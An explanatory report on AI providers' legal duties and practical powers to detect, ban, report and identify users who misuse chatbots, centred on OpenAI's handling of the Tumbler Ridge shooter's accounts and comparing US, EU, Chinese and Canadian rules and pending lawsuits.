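# What AI providers must do about misuse by their users, and what powers they have to do it

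## What does it mean for a provider's duties and powers not to match?

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers it to users through an app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or through a programming interface. Many users reach the model only through a deployer, a business that builds its own product on it. Most use is harmless, but some people misuse these models. Misuse means harming others or breaking the law with a model's help, and does not include harm that a model causes unprompted. The usual examples are fraud, malicious software, sexual images of children and planned violence. Governments, courts and the public increasingly expect providers to stop misuse. To do so, a provider must be able to see what users do, work out who they are, close their accounts, tell the police and warn other companies. Law, technology and users' rights limit each of these powers.

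### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Within two weeks the public learned that OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous summer.

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, flagged the account about eight months before the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral, meaning a report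 to the police on the company's own initiative. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", and OpenAI did not tell the police.

OpenAI staff disagreed about that second decision. The company confirmed that staff had considered a referral, CP24 reported in *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Some of the safety staff wanted the company to tell the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Vennavally-Rao in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

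The user then opened a second account. A journalist who read large parts of her ChatGPT history reported that her last exchanges were on the day of the attack. He told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had not answered when he asked whether its systems ever flagged the second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but according to O'Leary, the company found this account only after the shooter's name was public.

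OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Two weeks later it told the government that it had since loosened its referral criteria and would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not having alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Victims' families and the province have since sued.

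Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The RCMP already knew the household. Officers had answered mental-health calls about the shooter, and had once seized firearms from the home and returned them when their lawful owner petitioned. If OpenAI had referred the conversations, officers might have found them more alarming than a reviewer who didn't know the family would, or they might have added them to a file that had not led to lasting action before.

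### Five steps, and three things to ask of each

OpenAI's choices in this case fall into five steps: detecting possible misuse, reviewing it, suspending the account (temporarily or permanently), telling the police, and telling other providers. What the company had to do, was allowed to do and was able to do differed, so it helps to consider them separately at each step.

OpenAI detected the first account by scanning conversations under its own policies. Detecting the second account required recognising a person rather than a kind of conversation, and the company's system failed to do this. A provider can be good at identifying certain kinds of conversation but poor at recognising people.

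O'Leary described the reviewers' decision as based on "what we could see at that time", which probably did not include the police visits or the guns. No outside standard governed how they weighed that information. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026), an opinion piece for a Canadian internet-law clinic, mainly criticises Parliament for setting no clear framework for what an AI company must do once its systems detect possible danger. OpenAI could improve its review process without any change in the law, and says it has. According to the company, mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess hard cases, and a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack for a case to qualify.

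OpenAI suspended the person's account under its own usage policy. It had the permission and the technical means to do this, but it either lacked the means to keep the person out or had means that did not work.

Most of the criticism has been about OpenAI not telling the police. Giansante notes that in Canada, banks must flag transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals must report some patients they believe to be dangerous, while AI companies have no comparable legal duty to report. OpenAI evidently thought it was allowed to report the user. In the company's letter, O'Leary explained that it made no report because the threshold for one had not been met, cited no legal obstacle, and offered to change the company's own criteria. So in June 2025, OpenAI seems to have had the power to refer the user to the police but no duty to do so.

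OpenAI's stated reason for restraint deserves some weight, even though the company was under attack when it gave it. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrive unannounced. The statement is quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a piece by Edelson, a law firm highly critical of the company. A rule loose enough to catch this user would also catch others who were never going to hurt anyone, and police would visit some of them.

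The fifth step has had the least attention. Roblox, a gaming platform, also banned an account linked to the shooter, over a game that staged a virtual shooting, according to RED FM's *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect’s account prior to attack* (2026), which gives no date for the ban. US prosecutors allege that from November 2025 she discussed her preparations with another person in private messages on Discord, a chat service. Several companies therefore each had some of the relevant information. O’Leary's letter mentions no warning from OpenAI to any other company. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on fraud in business transactions, extends the theory of liability to cases where each firm's ability to deter wrongdoing depends on what other firms do. That fits the case of a banned user who can move to another service. But the companies' combined information might not have pointed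 to an attack on a particular school, and combining it would have meant sharing the private conversations of a teenager whom no court had found to have done anything wrong.

### Duty, power and safe harbour

A duty is something a provider must do or face a penalty or liability. A power is both the legal permission and the practical ability to do something to or about a user. Providers often have the permission without the ability. For example, a provider's terms may let it close any account for any reason, but it may still not know which accounts to close.

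American courts have struggled with this distinction in copyright cases for about a century. *Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (2021), a student note in the George Washington Law Review, describes two kinds of control that scholars have found in the cases. Legal control is a contractual right to restrict what someone does, and actual control is the practical ability to tell unlawful conduct from lawful conduct. OpenAI had legal control over the second account from the day it was opened, because it could shut the account at will, but it lacked actual control while it did not know whose account it was.

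A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability for an action it takes in good faith. It lowers the legal risk of acting, but does not require the company to act or give it the technical means to do so. The best-known example is section 230(c)(2) of the US Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that remove material they consider objectionable. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites commentary that this provision gives legal certainty to services that "police their premises", and that some courts have deferred heavily to companies' own claims of good faith. How far the provision covers AI models is a separate question.

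With these terms in hand, the mismatch can be stated, and it runs in both directions.

In one kind of mismatch, the law imposes a duty that the company has no power to meet. An early example comes from copyright law. In the early twentieth century, dance halls hired bands that played songs without a licence, and US courts held the halls' owners liable because they profited and had authority over the premises. According to the George Washington Law Review note, it made no difference whether the owner knew what the band would play or had any say in it. Courts in later cases have sometimes been less strict. One found that Visa's right to refuse its payment services to infringing websites did not amount to control over the infringement itself.

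The equivalent for an AI provider would be a statute ordering it to keep banned users out when it knows its customers only by an email address. The company could demand identity documents from everyone, turn away anyone who looks risky, or accept the fines as a cost of business. Much of the burden of the first two options would fall on harmless users, and under the third the company would still be failing to keep banned users out.

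Duties and powers also fail to match when a company has a power but does not have to explain to anyone how it uses it. Amazon's contract with outside sellers, which the same note cites as proof of how much control the company has, let Amazon withdraw its services at any time, at its sole discretion and without notice. A novelist who loses an account because a violent draft tripped the provider's filter may be in much the same position, since the provider need not give reasons or correct a mistake unless a law or contract requires it. The decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge user is another example. Giansante reports Eby's view that companies should not decide unilaterally whether to report such concerns. That is an objection to unaccountable discretion, and it applies whether or not the company chooses to report.

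Wrongful uses of a provider's powers are much harder to see than failures to act. A failure to act may lead to victims, lawsuits and an inquiry, while a wrongful ban usually leaves one annoyed or frightened person with nobody to complain to. Political pressure will therefore tend to add duties. If a new duty comes with a safe harbour and no obligations to the user, it gives the company a reason to use its powers more freely.

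### When should a private company answer for someone else's wrongdoing?

Lawyers had a framework for this long before AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise parties who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it but could prevent it. He focused on gatekeepers, private parties that can disrupt wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign off a fraudulent client's books. The George Washington Law Review note summarises his four conditions for gatekeeper liability to succeed: direct penalties on the wrongdoer are inadequate, the gatekeeper's private incentives to step in are too weak, the gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, and the law can induce it to do so at a reasonable cost.

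Direct penalties fail against some kinds of misuse but not others, which counts against having one rule for all of them. A person who means to die at the end of an attack has little to fear from a court. Fraudsters who work from abroad are often out of reach, a problem that banks and telephone companies share with AI providers. But the local police can find a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate.

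Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue in *Foundations For Platform Liability* that online platforms have too little incentive to police bad actors, partly because many of the victims are outside the platform's network and the platform loses nothing when they are harmed. The people shot in Tumbler Ridge were in that position with respect to OpenAI. A bank has somewhat more incentive, because the victim of a scam is often its own customer, though a launderer's victims are not. A telephone company earns money from calls whoever makes them. OpenAI did have some incentive to act, since it scanned for violence and banned the account with no apparent legal duty to do either. That incentive was enough for it to ban the account, which meant losing one user, but not to refer the case to the police. The company would say that it made no referral because of privacy, not money.

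The third condition gives AI providers the most trouble. The legal scholar Assaf Hamdani has proposed a stricter version, which the note also reports: an intermediary should face liability only if it can cheaply tell law-breaking clients from law-abiding ones and cheaply prevent the wrong. A bank generally knows its customer's legal name and can stop a fraud by holding the payment. A telephone company sees patterns of calls and numbers, which callers can fake, and can block a call without knowing what anyone says on it. An AI provider may see far more, including the user's own words, but it is often unclear whether those words express a plan, a story or a bad mood. Withholding the model also may not stop the act, since a person can fire a rifle without a chatbot. Refusing service does more where the model itself produces something harmful, such as a fake image or malicious code, at least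 until the user finds another model.

The last condition, reasonable cost, includes burdens on people other than the gatekeeper. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, describes how banks under money-laundering rules compete to look stricter than their rivals so that criminals will go elsewhere, until all of them do more checking than is good for society and drop whole groups of risky but innocent customers. Cortés, then at a free-expression centre in Argentina, argued that much of the online conduct governments want to control fails Kraakman's test, because the controls also restrict lawful speech and burden start-ups most. Spier and Van Loo accept that liability can discourage useful activity, but they argue that this risk should affect how strict the standard is and how large the damages are, rather than rule liability out. That also seems the better reading of Kraakman, since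 his condition allows reasonable costs.

This is harder to apply to Tumbler Ridge, because Kraakman's gatekeeper blocks misconduct, while the main demand on OpenAI is that it should have reported it. Huang treats blocking and reporting as separate tasks with separate incentives, with auditors as the usual example of blocking and banks of reporting. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal, inspired by money-laundering rules, under which a gatekeeper would meet its duty by reporting its suspicions, with no obligation to stop the client. An AI provider could meet such a duty far more easily than a duty to prevent violence, because it would only have to report and the police would be responsible for prevention. But over-reporting would become the safe course for the company, which would hurt harmless users and burden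 the officers who have to sort through the reports.

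## What does the law already require providers to do about misuse?

The law can require a gatekeeper to report wrongdoing or to prevent it. So far, AI providers have few duties of either kind, but more reporting duties than prevention duties. Existing and proposed rules impose four kinds of duty: detecting misuse, acting on it (for example, by interrupting a conversation or closing an account), reporting it to an authority, and publishing a policy on how the provider does these things. Very few rules directly require detection. Most apply only once the provider knows about misuse, so a provider that monitors its users less will have less to report.

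### Reporting what the provider already knows

The firmest duty in the United States is to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code applies to companies that offer the public electronic communication, storage or processing services. A company that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent CSAM offence must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" to a tip line run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit. Since 2024 companies have also had to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The maximums are somewhat lower for smaller companies.

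Congress wrote the section long before chatbots existed, but a hosted AI model fits its description of a processing service well enough. The federal definition of the material also includes computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from a photograph of a real child. It covers only visual depictions, not written stories.

The same section states that it does not require a provider to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences, so a provider that never scans can comply without filing a single report. The law leaves scanning optional partly because a company that searches on the state's orders may count as the state's agent, and the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would then apply to it. Many large companies scan anyway, and the volume of their reports has caused problems. For CSAM, then, American law imposes a duty to report, permits providers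 to carry it out and, in a companion section, shields them from most lawsuits over their reports. If a user seems only to be planning such an offence, the provider may report but does not have to.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers far more kinds of crime. It applies when any hosting service learns of information suggesting that someone has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a crime involving "a threat to the life or safety of a person or persons". The service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which country is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Here too, the duty depends on what the company already knows, since the Act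 rules out any general obligation to monitor.

It is less clear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. Saved chats and uploaded files fit that definition fairly well. The model's answers fit it badly, because the provider's own system produces them. A business customer's prompts also fit badly if the provider deletes them at once, because the customer has not asked for storage. Article 18 probably covers what people type into a consumer chatbot that keeps their history, though a provider could argue that storage is incidental to a service whose purpose is to generate text.

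Article 18 also sets a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's reviewers looked for in June 2025. The EU rule requires only a suspicion that a crime is likely. If the Tumbler Ridge user had lived in France, and if the article covers chatbots, the employees who wanted to call the police could have cited it. They might still have lost the argument, since people can disagree about what is likely.

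### Interrupting, restricting and reviewing

American states have focused more on suicide than on violence. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies that offer them to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

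California's equivalent, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. An operator must keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis line, and publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027 it must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The legislature's analysts read the law as covering general assistants as well as apps sold as artificial friends, and they name ChatGPT and Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots.

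A company can meet both states' requirements without any employee reading a conversation, because the software detects a user's distress and displays a telephone number. Neither law's crisis protocol covers users who want to hurt someone else.

A Californian bill, AB 1988, would change both of those things. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis prepared for a hearing in April, describes how. The operator would have to run a system that detects any "credible crisis expression", meaning a statement that, judged in context and not by keywords alone, reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would warn the user and give the details of a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop producing conversation until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

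The moderator would then decide what to do under a policy that the operator had written and published. The options include ending the pause, suspending or cancelling the account, and notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities". The bill would require the moderator to record the reasons for the decision, but would not require any particular outcome. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI already had human reviewers and had made a decision, so AB 1988 would have added a duty to publish a policy and record the reasons, but no duty to call the police.

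The bill would also affect people who are in no danger of harming anyone. A user who made two dark remarks in three days would lose access to the chatbot until someone reviewed the file, and the committee's summary includes no deadline for doing so. The operator could not describe the pause as a punishment, though some users would surely take it as one. A trade group for broadband and video companies opposed the bill, arguing that its definition of a companion chatbot, borrowed from SB 243, is too broad. In April the bill still had to pass the privacy committee and then go to the Health Committee.

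China imposes a broader duty to act than any of these. Article 14 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must respond with measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or ending the service. It must also keep the records and report to the competent authorities. The provider must take these steps in accordance with the law and its agreement with the user, so the article both imposes the duties and recognises the powers needed to meet them.

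In form, this is the closest match between duty and power in any of the rules considered here. That removes the company's dilemma but doesn't by itself protect users, because the effect on them depends on what the state treats as illegal. In China that includes a good deal of political speech, so a provider there has the same clear legal basis for reporting a dissident as for reporting a fraudster.

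### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. Most of the public argument has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. For AI providers, the important parts are the duties to interrupt certain conversations and to disclose how they deal with the police.

The first-reading text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers any publicly available AI system that converses in a human-like way and "is capable of being used" to simulate a sustained relationship. Geist, a Canadian law professor, points out in *Everything All At Once* that this tests what a system can do, not what it is for, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet it. The duties would apply only to services above a certain number of users and to smaller ones that the cabinet designates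 as posing a significant risk. Regulations would set that number later, and other regulations could exempt systems that serve only specified purposes.

Section 51 requires operators to have measures that take effect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The service must then "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Unlike New York's and California's current laws, section 51 covers threats to others. It does not require the operator to close the account, have an employee read the conversation or tell anyone outside the company.

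Section 12 of the bill states that nothing in the Act requires an operator to "proactively search content" for harmful content, which is defined to include content actively threatening violence. But a service can interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill only if something detects that expression. Sections 12 and 51 are compatible if the model detects it while processing each message, with no separate search and no alert to staff. A provider could then comply fully with section 51 without any of its staff knowing that a user had threatened a school. Section 52 would allow regulations to add measures for the same situations, and its wording is wide enough to include alerts to staff.

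The provisions on the police require operators to disclose their practices. Each operator must file a digital safety plan with a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version of it. The plan must describe "the criteria and processes, if any," by which the operator decides whether to notify the police about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each.

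The words "if any" mean that a provider with no criteria can comply by disclosing that it has none. The public would also see less than the Commission. The published plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and any other details of it that could prejudice an investigation, and the operator may withhold trade secrets and confidential technical information. An operator might try to withhold part of its criteria as confidential technical information, arguing that users who know the threshold can stay below it.

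A count of notifications also leaves out decisions not to refer, such as the one in the Tumbler Ridge case. If a company reports 50 referrals, the reader cannot tell whether it considered 60 cases or 6,000, or how many of the 50 were false positives. The Commission could require these figures by regulation, since the bill lets it add to the list of required information.

Social media companies and some other online services would have to make the same disclosures. But the bill exempts their private messaging features from all its duties, so it would not cover the shooter's alleged Discord messages. Chatbot conversations are not exempt, although many users probably consider them at least as private.

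Geist reads the disclosure rules as a deliberate refusal to impose mandatory reporting despite the pressure after the shooting. He had argued for this outcome because he thought a duty to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. The bill leaves the question open. A minister must begin a review of the Act within three years of the review provision coming into force, and every five years after that (Geist calls it simply a five-year review). The report must assess, after consultation with the RCMP, how well voluntary notification works, and must recommend whether to make it compulsory. It is due in Parliament within a year of the review's completion, so the recommendation could arrive more than four years after the law takes effect.

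A breach of the Act or its regulations could bring a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. An operator that proves it took due care has a defence. The higher maximum of 5% or $20 million, which the law firm Torys highlights in *Bill C-34* (2026), applies to offences such as defying an order of the Commission or lying to it. Nobody could go to prison for failing to pay. According to Geist, the maximums are roughly half those in the government's previous attempt, Bill C-63, which lapsed before the 2025 election.

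The bill is not law. The culture minister, Marc Miller, defended it before the House of Commons heritage committee on 1 December (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). By 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and amendments were to follow in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which amendments pass. If the bill becomes law, the cabinet would still have to appoint the Commission's members, and the Commission would have to publish its draft regulations for comment before any took effect, according to Torys.

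### Laws on the most powerful models

Legislators have also passed laws on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, but these have almost nothing to do with individual users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Most dangerous users fall outside these reporting duties because of how the law defines an incident. The definition includes, for example, injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a single event, of a few listed kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion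 in damage. One listed kind is a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A shooter who discusses guns with a chatbot would fall far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes a little closer. Providers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on the most capable models lists possible safeguards, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. Providers must report serious incidents, including deaths, to the EU's AI Office, which regulates AI models. The reports come after the harm and concern the model more than the person who used it.

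The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, so it creates no legal duty. The steps that Reuters reported in December, internal safety teams and outside auditors, are ways for companies to check themselves.

### Duties that courts create

Courts can impose a duty even if no legislature has written one. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the harm as a result. If a court accepts that an AI provider owed this duty to people who don't use its service, every other provider in that jurisdiction learns what it must do to avoid paying damages.

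American courts generally don't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's crime, but they make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person. The leading case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, arose after a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later limited this liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

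The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need a court to recognise something similar for a chatbot company. By September 2026 there were 37 claims against OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier blamed the 30 newest on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation and said the province meant to join the litigation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Their demands include identity checks on users and referrals to the police. A court order granting these demands would require more of OpenAI than Bill C-34 would require of companies across the industry.

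OpenAI has contested both the claims in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and where they were filed. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers said that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If that argument succeeds, a Canadian court would apply its own test for a duty of care, which depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and how close the parties' relationship was.

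On 7 December OpenAI argued that it had no duty to alert the police. It told the court that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post relaying TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

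The comparison with a therapist partly helps both OpenAI and the plaintiffs. A therapist is trained to judge danger, sees patients face to face and accepts responsibility for their care. OpenAI has an enormous number of users and no such role, and if the shooter named no target, there was no specific person to warn. But the reasoning in *Tarasoff* rested largely on knowledge of the danger and the ability to do something about it, and OpenAI's reviewers had read the conversations and thought them serious enough to ban the user. American law also requires anyone who takes on the task of protecting others, even voluntarily, to do it with reasonable care. Plaintiffs can argue that a company with a system for spotting violent users has taken on such a task. A drawback of this argument is that a provider that never looked for violent users would be safer from it.

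The 1,800 refusals OpenAI cited support the claim that its product did not readily help the shooter. They could also count against the company by suggesting that its systems had many signs of a problem, though refusals alone do not show what any employee knew.

Aiding and abetting looks harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's supporters from their services. The court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and held that offering a service to everyone on the same terms was not enough. The plaintiffs may answer that a chatbot, unlike a social media feed, composes its replies to one person. They will also have to prove causation, and OpenAI could argue that a referral would have changed nothing because the RCMP had already had contact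 with the household.

In the only ruling reported so far, issued days before the December motion, a federal judge refused OpenAI's request to seal the shooter's conversations entirely and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny. The court has not yet decided whether the company owed the victims anything.

Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour before any judgment, because the company has to plan for the chance of losing. But they regulate unevenly. A statute can set a threshold in advance, while a negligence verdict establishes only that a company failed to take reasonable care in one case, which the jury examines knowing how it ended. The many similar conversations that led to no harm are not before the court, and users whom a company wrongly reported usually are not either, so this kind of suit pushes companies to make more referrals.

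### The rules compared

| Rule | Detect | Act | Report | Publish | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CSAM law, section 2258A | No duty to search | No | Yes, to a national tip line, once the provider knows | No | In force |
| New York AI companion law | Reasonable efforts, for suicide and self-harm | Refer user to a crisis service | No | No | In force |
| California SB 243 | Implied by the protocol | Refer user to a crisis service | Annual figures to a state health office from July 2027 | Yes, the protocol | In force |
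| California AB 1988 | Yes, for harm to self or others | Warn, pause, human review | Optional for individual cases; annual figures to the state | Yes, the policy | Bill; before Assembly committees in April 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | No general duty to monitor | Not under this article | Yes, suspected crimes threatening life or safety | Not under this article | In force; application to chatbots arguable |
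| China's generative AI measures, Article 14 | Applies on discovery | Warn, restrict, suspend or end service | Yes, illegal activity | Not under this article | In force |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | No duty to search, but must recognise threats in order to interrupt | Interrupt and refer user to a crisis service | No; a later review must consider it | Yes, police criteria "if any" and notifications | Bill; in committee |
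| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Not for individual users | Not for individual users | Major safety incidents only | Yes, a safety framework | SB 53 in force; RAISE due January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Filtering listed as a possible safeguard | Vetted access listed as a possible safeguard | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Limited | Voluntary |
| Tumbler Ridge lawsuits | Identity checks demanded | Depends on the ruling | Police referrals demanded | Depends on the ruling | No ruling on liability |

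## What can a provider see, and whom can it identify?

Many of the duties described so far begin only when a provider knows about misuse. What it can know depends largely on whether the user reaches the model through the provider's own app, a programming interface, a deployer's product or a copy running on the user's own machine.

### What each form of service lets the provider see

A provider can see the most when people use its consumer app. Apps like ChatGPT usually keep conversations so that users can return to them, and the provider can search that history for signs of misuse. That history is useful because, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message that seems harmless alone may look more worrying as part of a pattern within one long conversation or across several.

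With a programming interface, a customer's software sends text to the model and gets a reply. The provider may keep these exchanges for a short time to check for abuse, or not at all. Some business customers, such as hospitals or law firms, may have good reasons to insist on "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't store requests after processing them. The provider's software can still examine and refuse a request while the model is handling it, but no employee can read the request later or compare it with the customer's earlier ones. Such a provider could interrupt a user who threatens violence, as Canada's Bill C-34 would require, but would have little to review or to show the police.

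A provider with poor visibility into how its model is used can limit access to it. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, it warned that it might limit access for customers with zero data retention and for people using third-party platforms. OpenAI knows less about who is using the model on those platforms and why.

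A provider can store every word sent through a deployer's product and still not know which user wrote it. Suppose a tutoring company builds a homework helper on a provider's model, and one pupil asks it for a fake nude of a classmate. The provider receives the request under the tutoring company's account. The company may know the pupil's name, but the provider doesn't unless the company passes on something that identifies the pupil. The provider can ask the company to find and remove the pupil, or it can suspend the company, which would cut off every other pupil too.

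The provider sees nothing when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, so it receives no prompts from these users and has no accounts to suspend. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, concludes that content moderation is not feasible for these models and notes that users can easily reverse safety training. Websites that host models for download can remove a dangerous one, but their enforcement varies and removal does not affect copies that people already have. Developers could not comply with a law ordering them to detect misuse of those copies, so any workable duty would have to concern what they do before release.

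### From automated flag to human reader

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, too many for staff to read every conversation, so software makes the first selection. The company says it uses classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), reasoning models and hash matching. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file. If an uploaded file's hash matches one on a list made from known illegal images, the file is almost certainly a copy of that image. Hash matching makes few mistakes but misses images that nobody has listed. Classifiers can detect new material and threatening text, though they make more mistakes.

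Trained staff then assess what the software has flagged. OpenAI says these staff have limited access to user information and consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation of the usage policies or pass the case on for closer review. If the violation warrants a ban, the company aims to revoke the user's access immediately, which may include closing the person's other accounts and trying to block new ones. Users can appeal. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria.

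OpenAI's account of this process includes no figures for how many conversations the software flags or how often reviewers find nothing wrong. Those figures matter because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning violence, and its software flags 90% of those 500 and one in 10,000 harmless users. It would then flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A stranger might read a private conversation from each of those 50,000 harmless users. Making the software more sensitive might catch some of the 50 dangerous people it missed, but it would also flag more harmless users. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary promised the Canadian government that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use, but did not say whether OpenAI expected to raise or lower them.

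### From an account to a person

Reviewers who decide that a user is dangerous may still not know who the user is. Many accounts start with an email address, which people can usually create without proving their name. A phone number links the account to a telephone subscription, but the AI provider may not know the subscriber's name even if the telephone company does. A payment card is better evidence because a bank has normally checked the holder's identity, but users of free services don't need to give one. The provider can also record the type of device and the internet address, which suggests a rough location. None of this proves who is typing, since families share computers and a whole school may share one internet address.

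A banned user can therefore return with a new account unless the provider recognises that it belongs to the same person, usually by comparing details like these. A provider that requires a close match will miss some people who return, while one that accepts a loose match will shut out siblings, housemates and classmates who did nothing wrong. It makes sense to risk wrongly shutting out more people after a ban for threatening violence than after a ban for spam. OpenAI seems to be moving in that direction, since O'Leary committed the company to giving priority to the highest-risk offenders. It found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after it had a name to look for, and an identity check would give a provider a verified name.

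### Which users must prove who they are

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both ask some customers for identity documents. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify their identity to use some advanced models through its programming interface. It said this was to reduce unsafe use, according to Singh in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*.

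OpenAI's current *API Organization Verification* rules allow it to check a business, an individual or both before giving them access to certain products, features or models. A business supplies its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. An individual photographs an original government-issued identity document and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which should make it harder for a banned customer to return with the same passport. But customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, so the check mainly protects the restricted features.

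OpenAI also occasionally asks users to prove that they are eligible for its services, for example with a copy of a government ID. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions.

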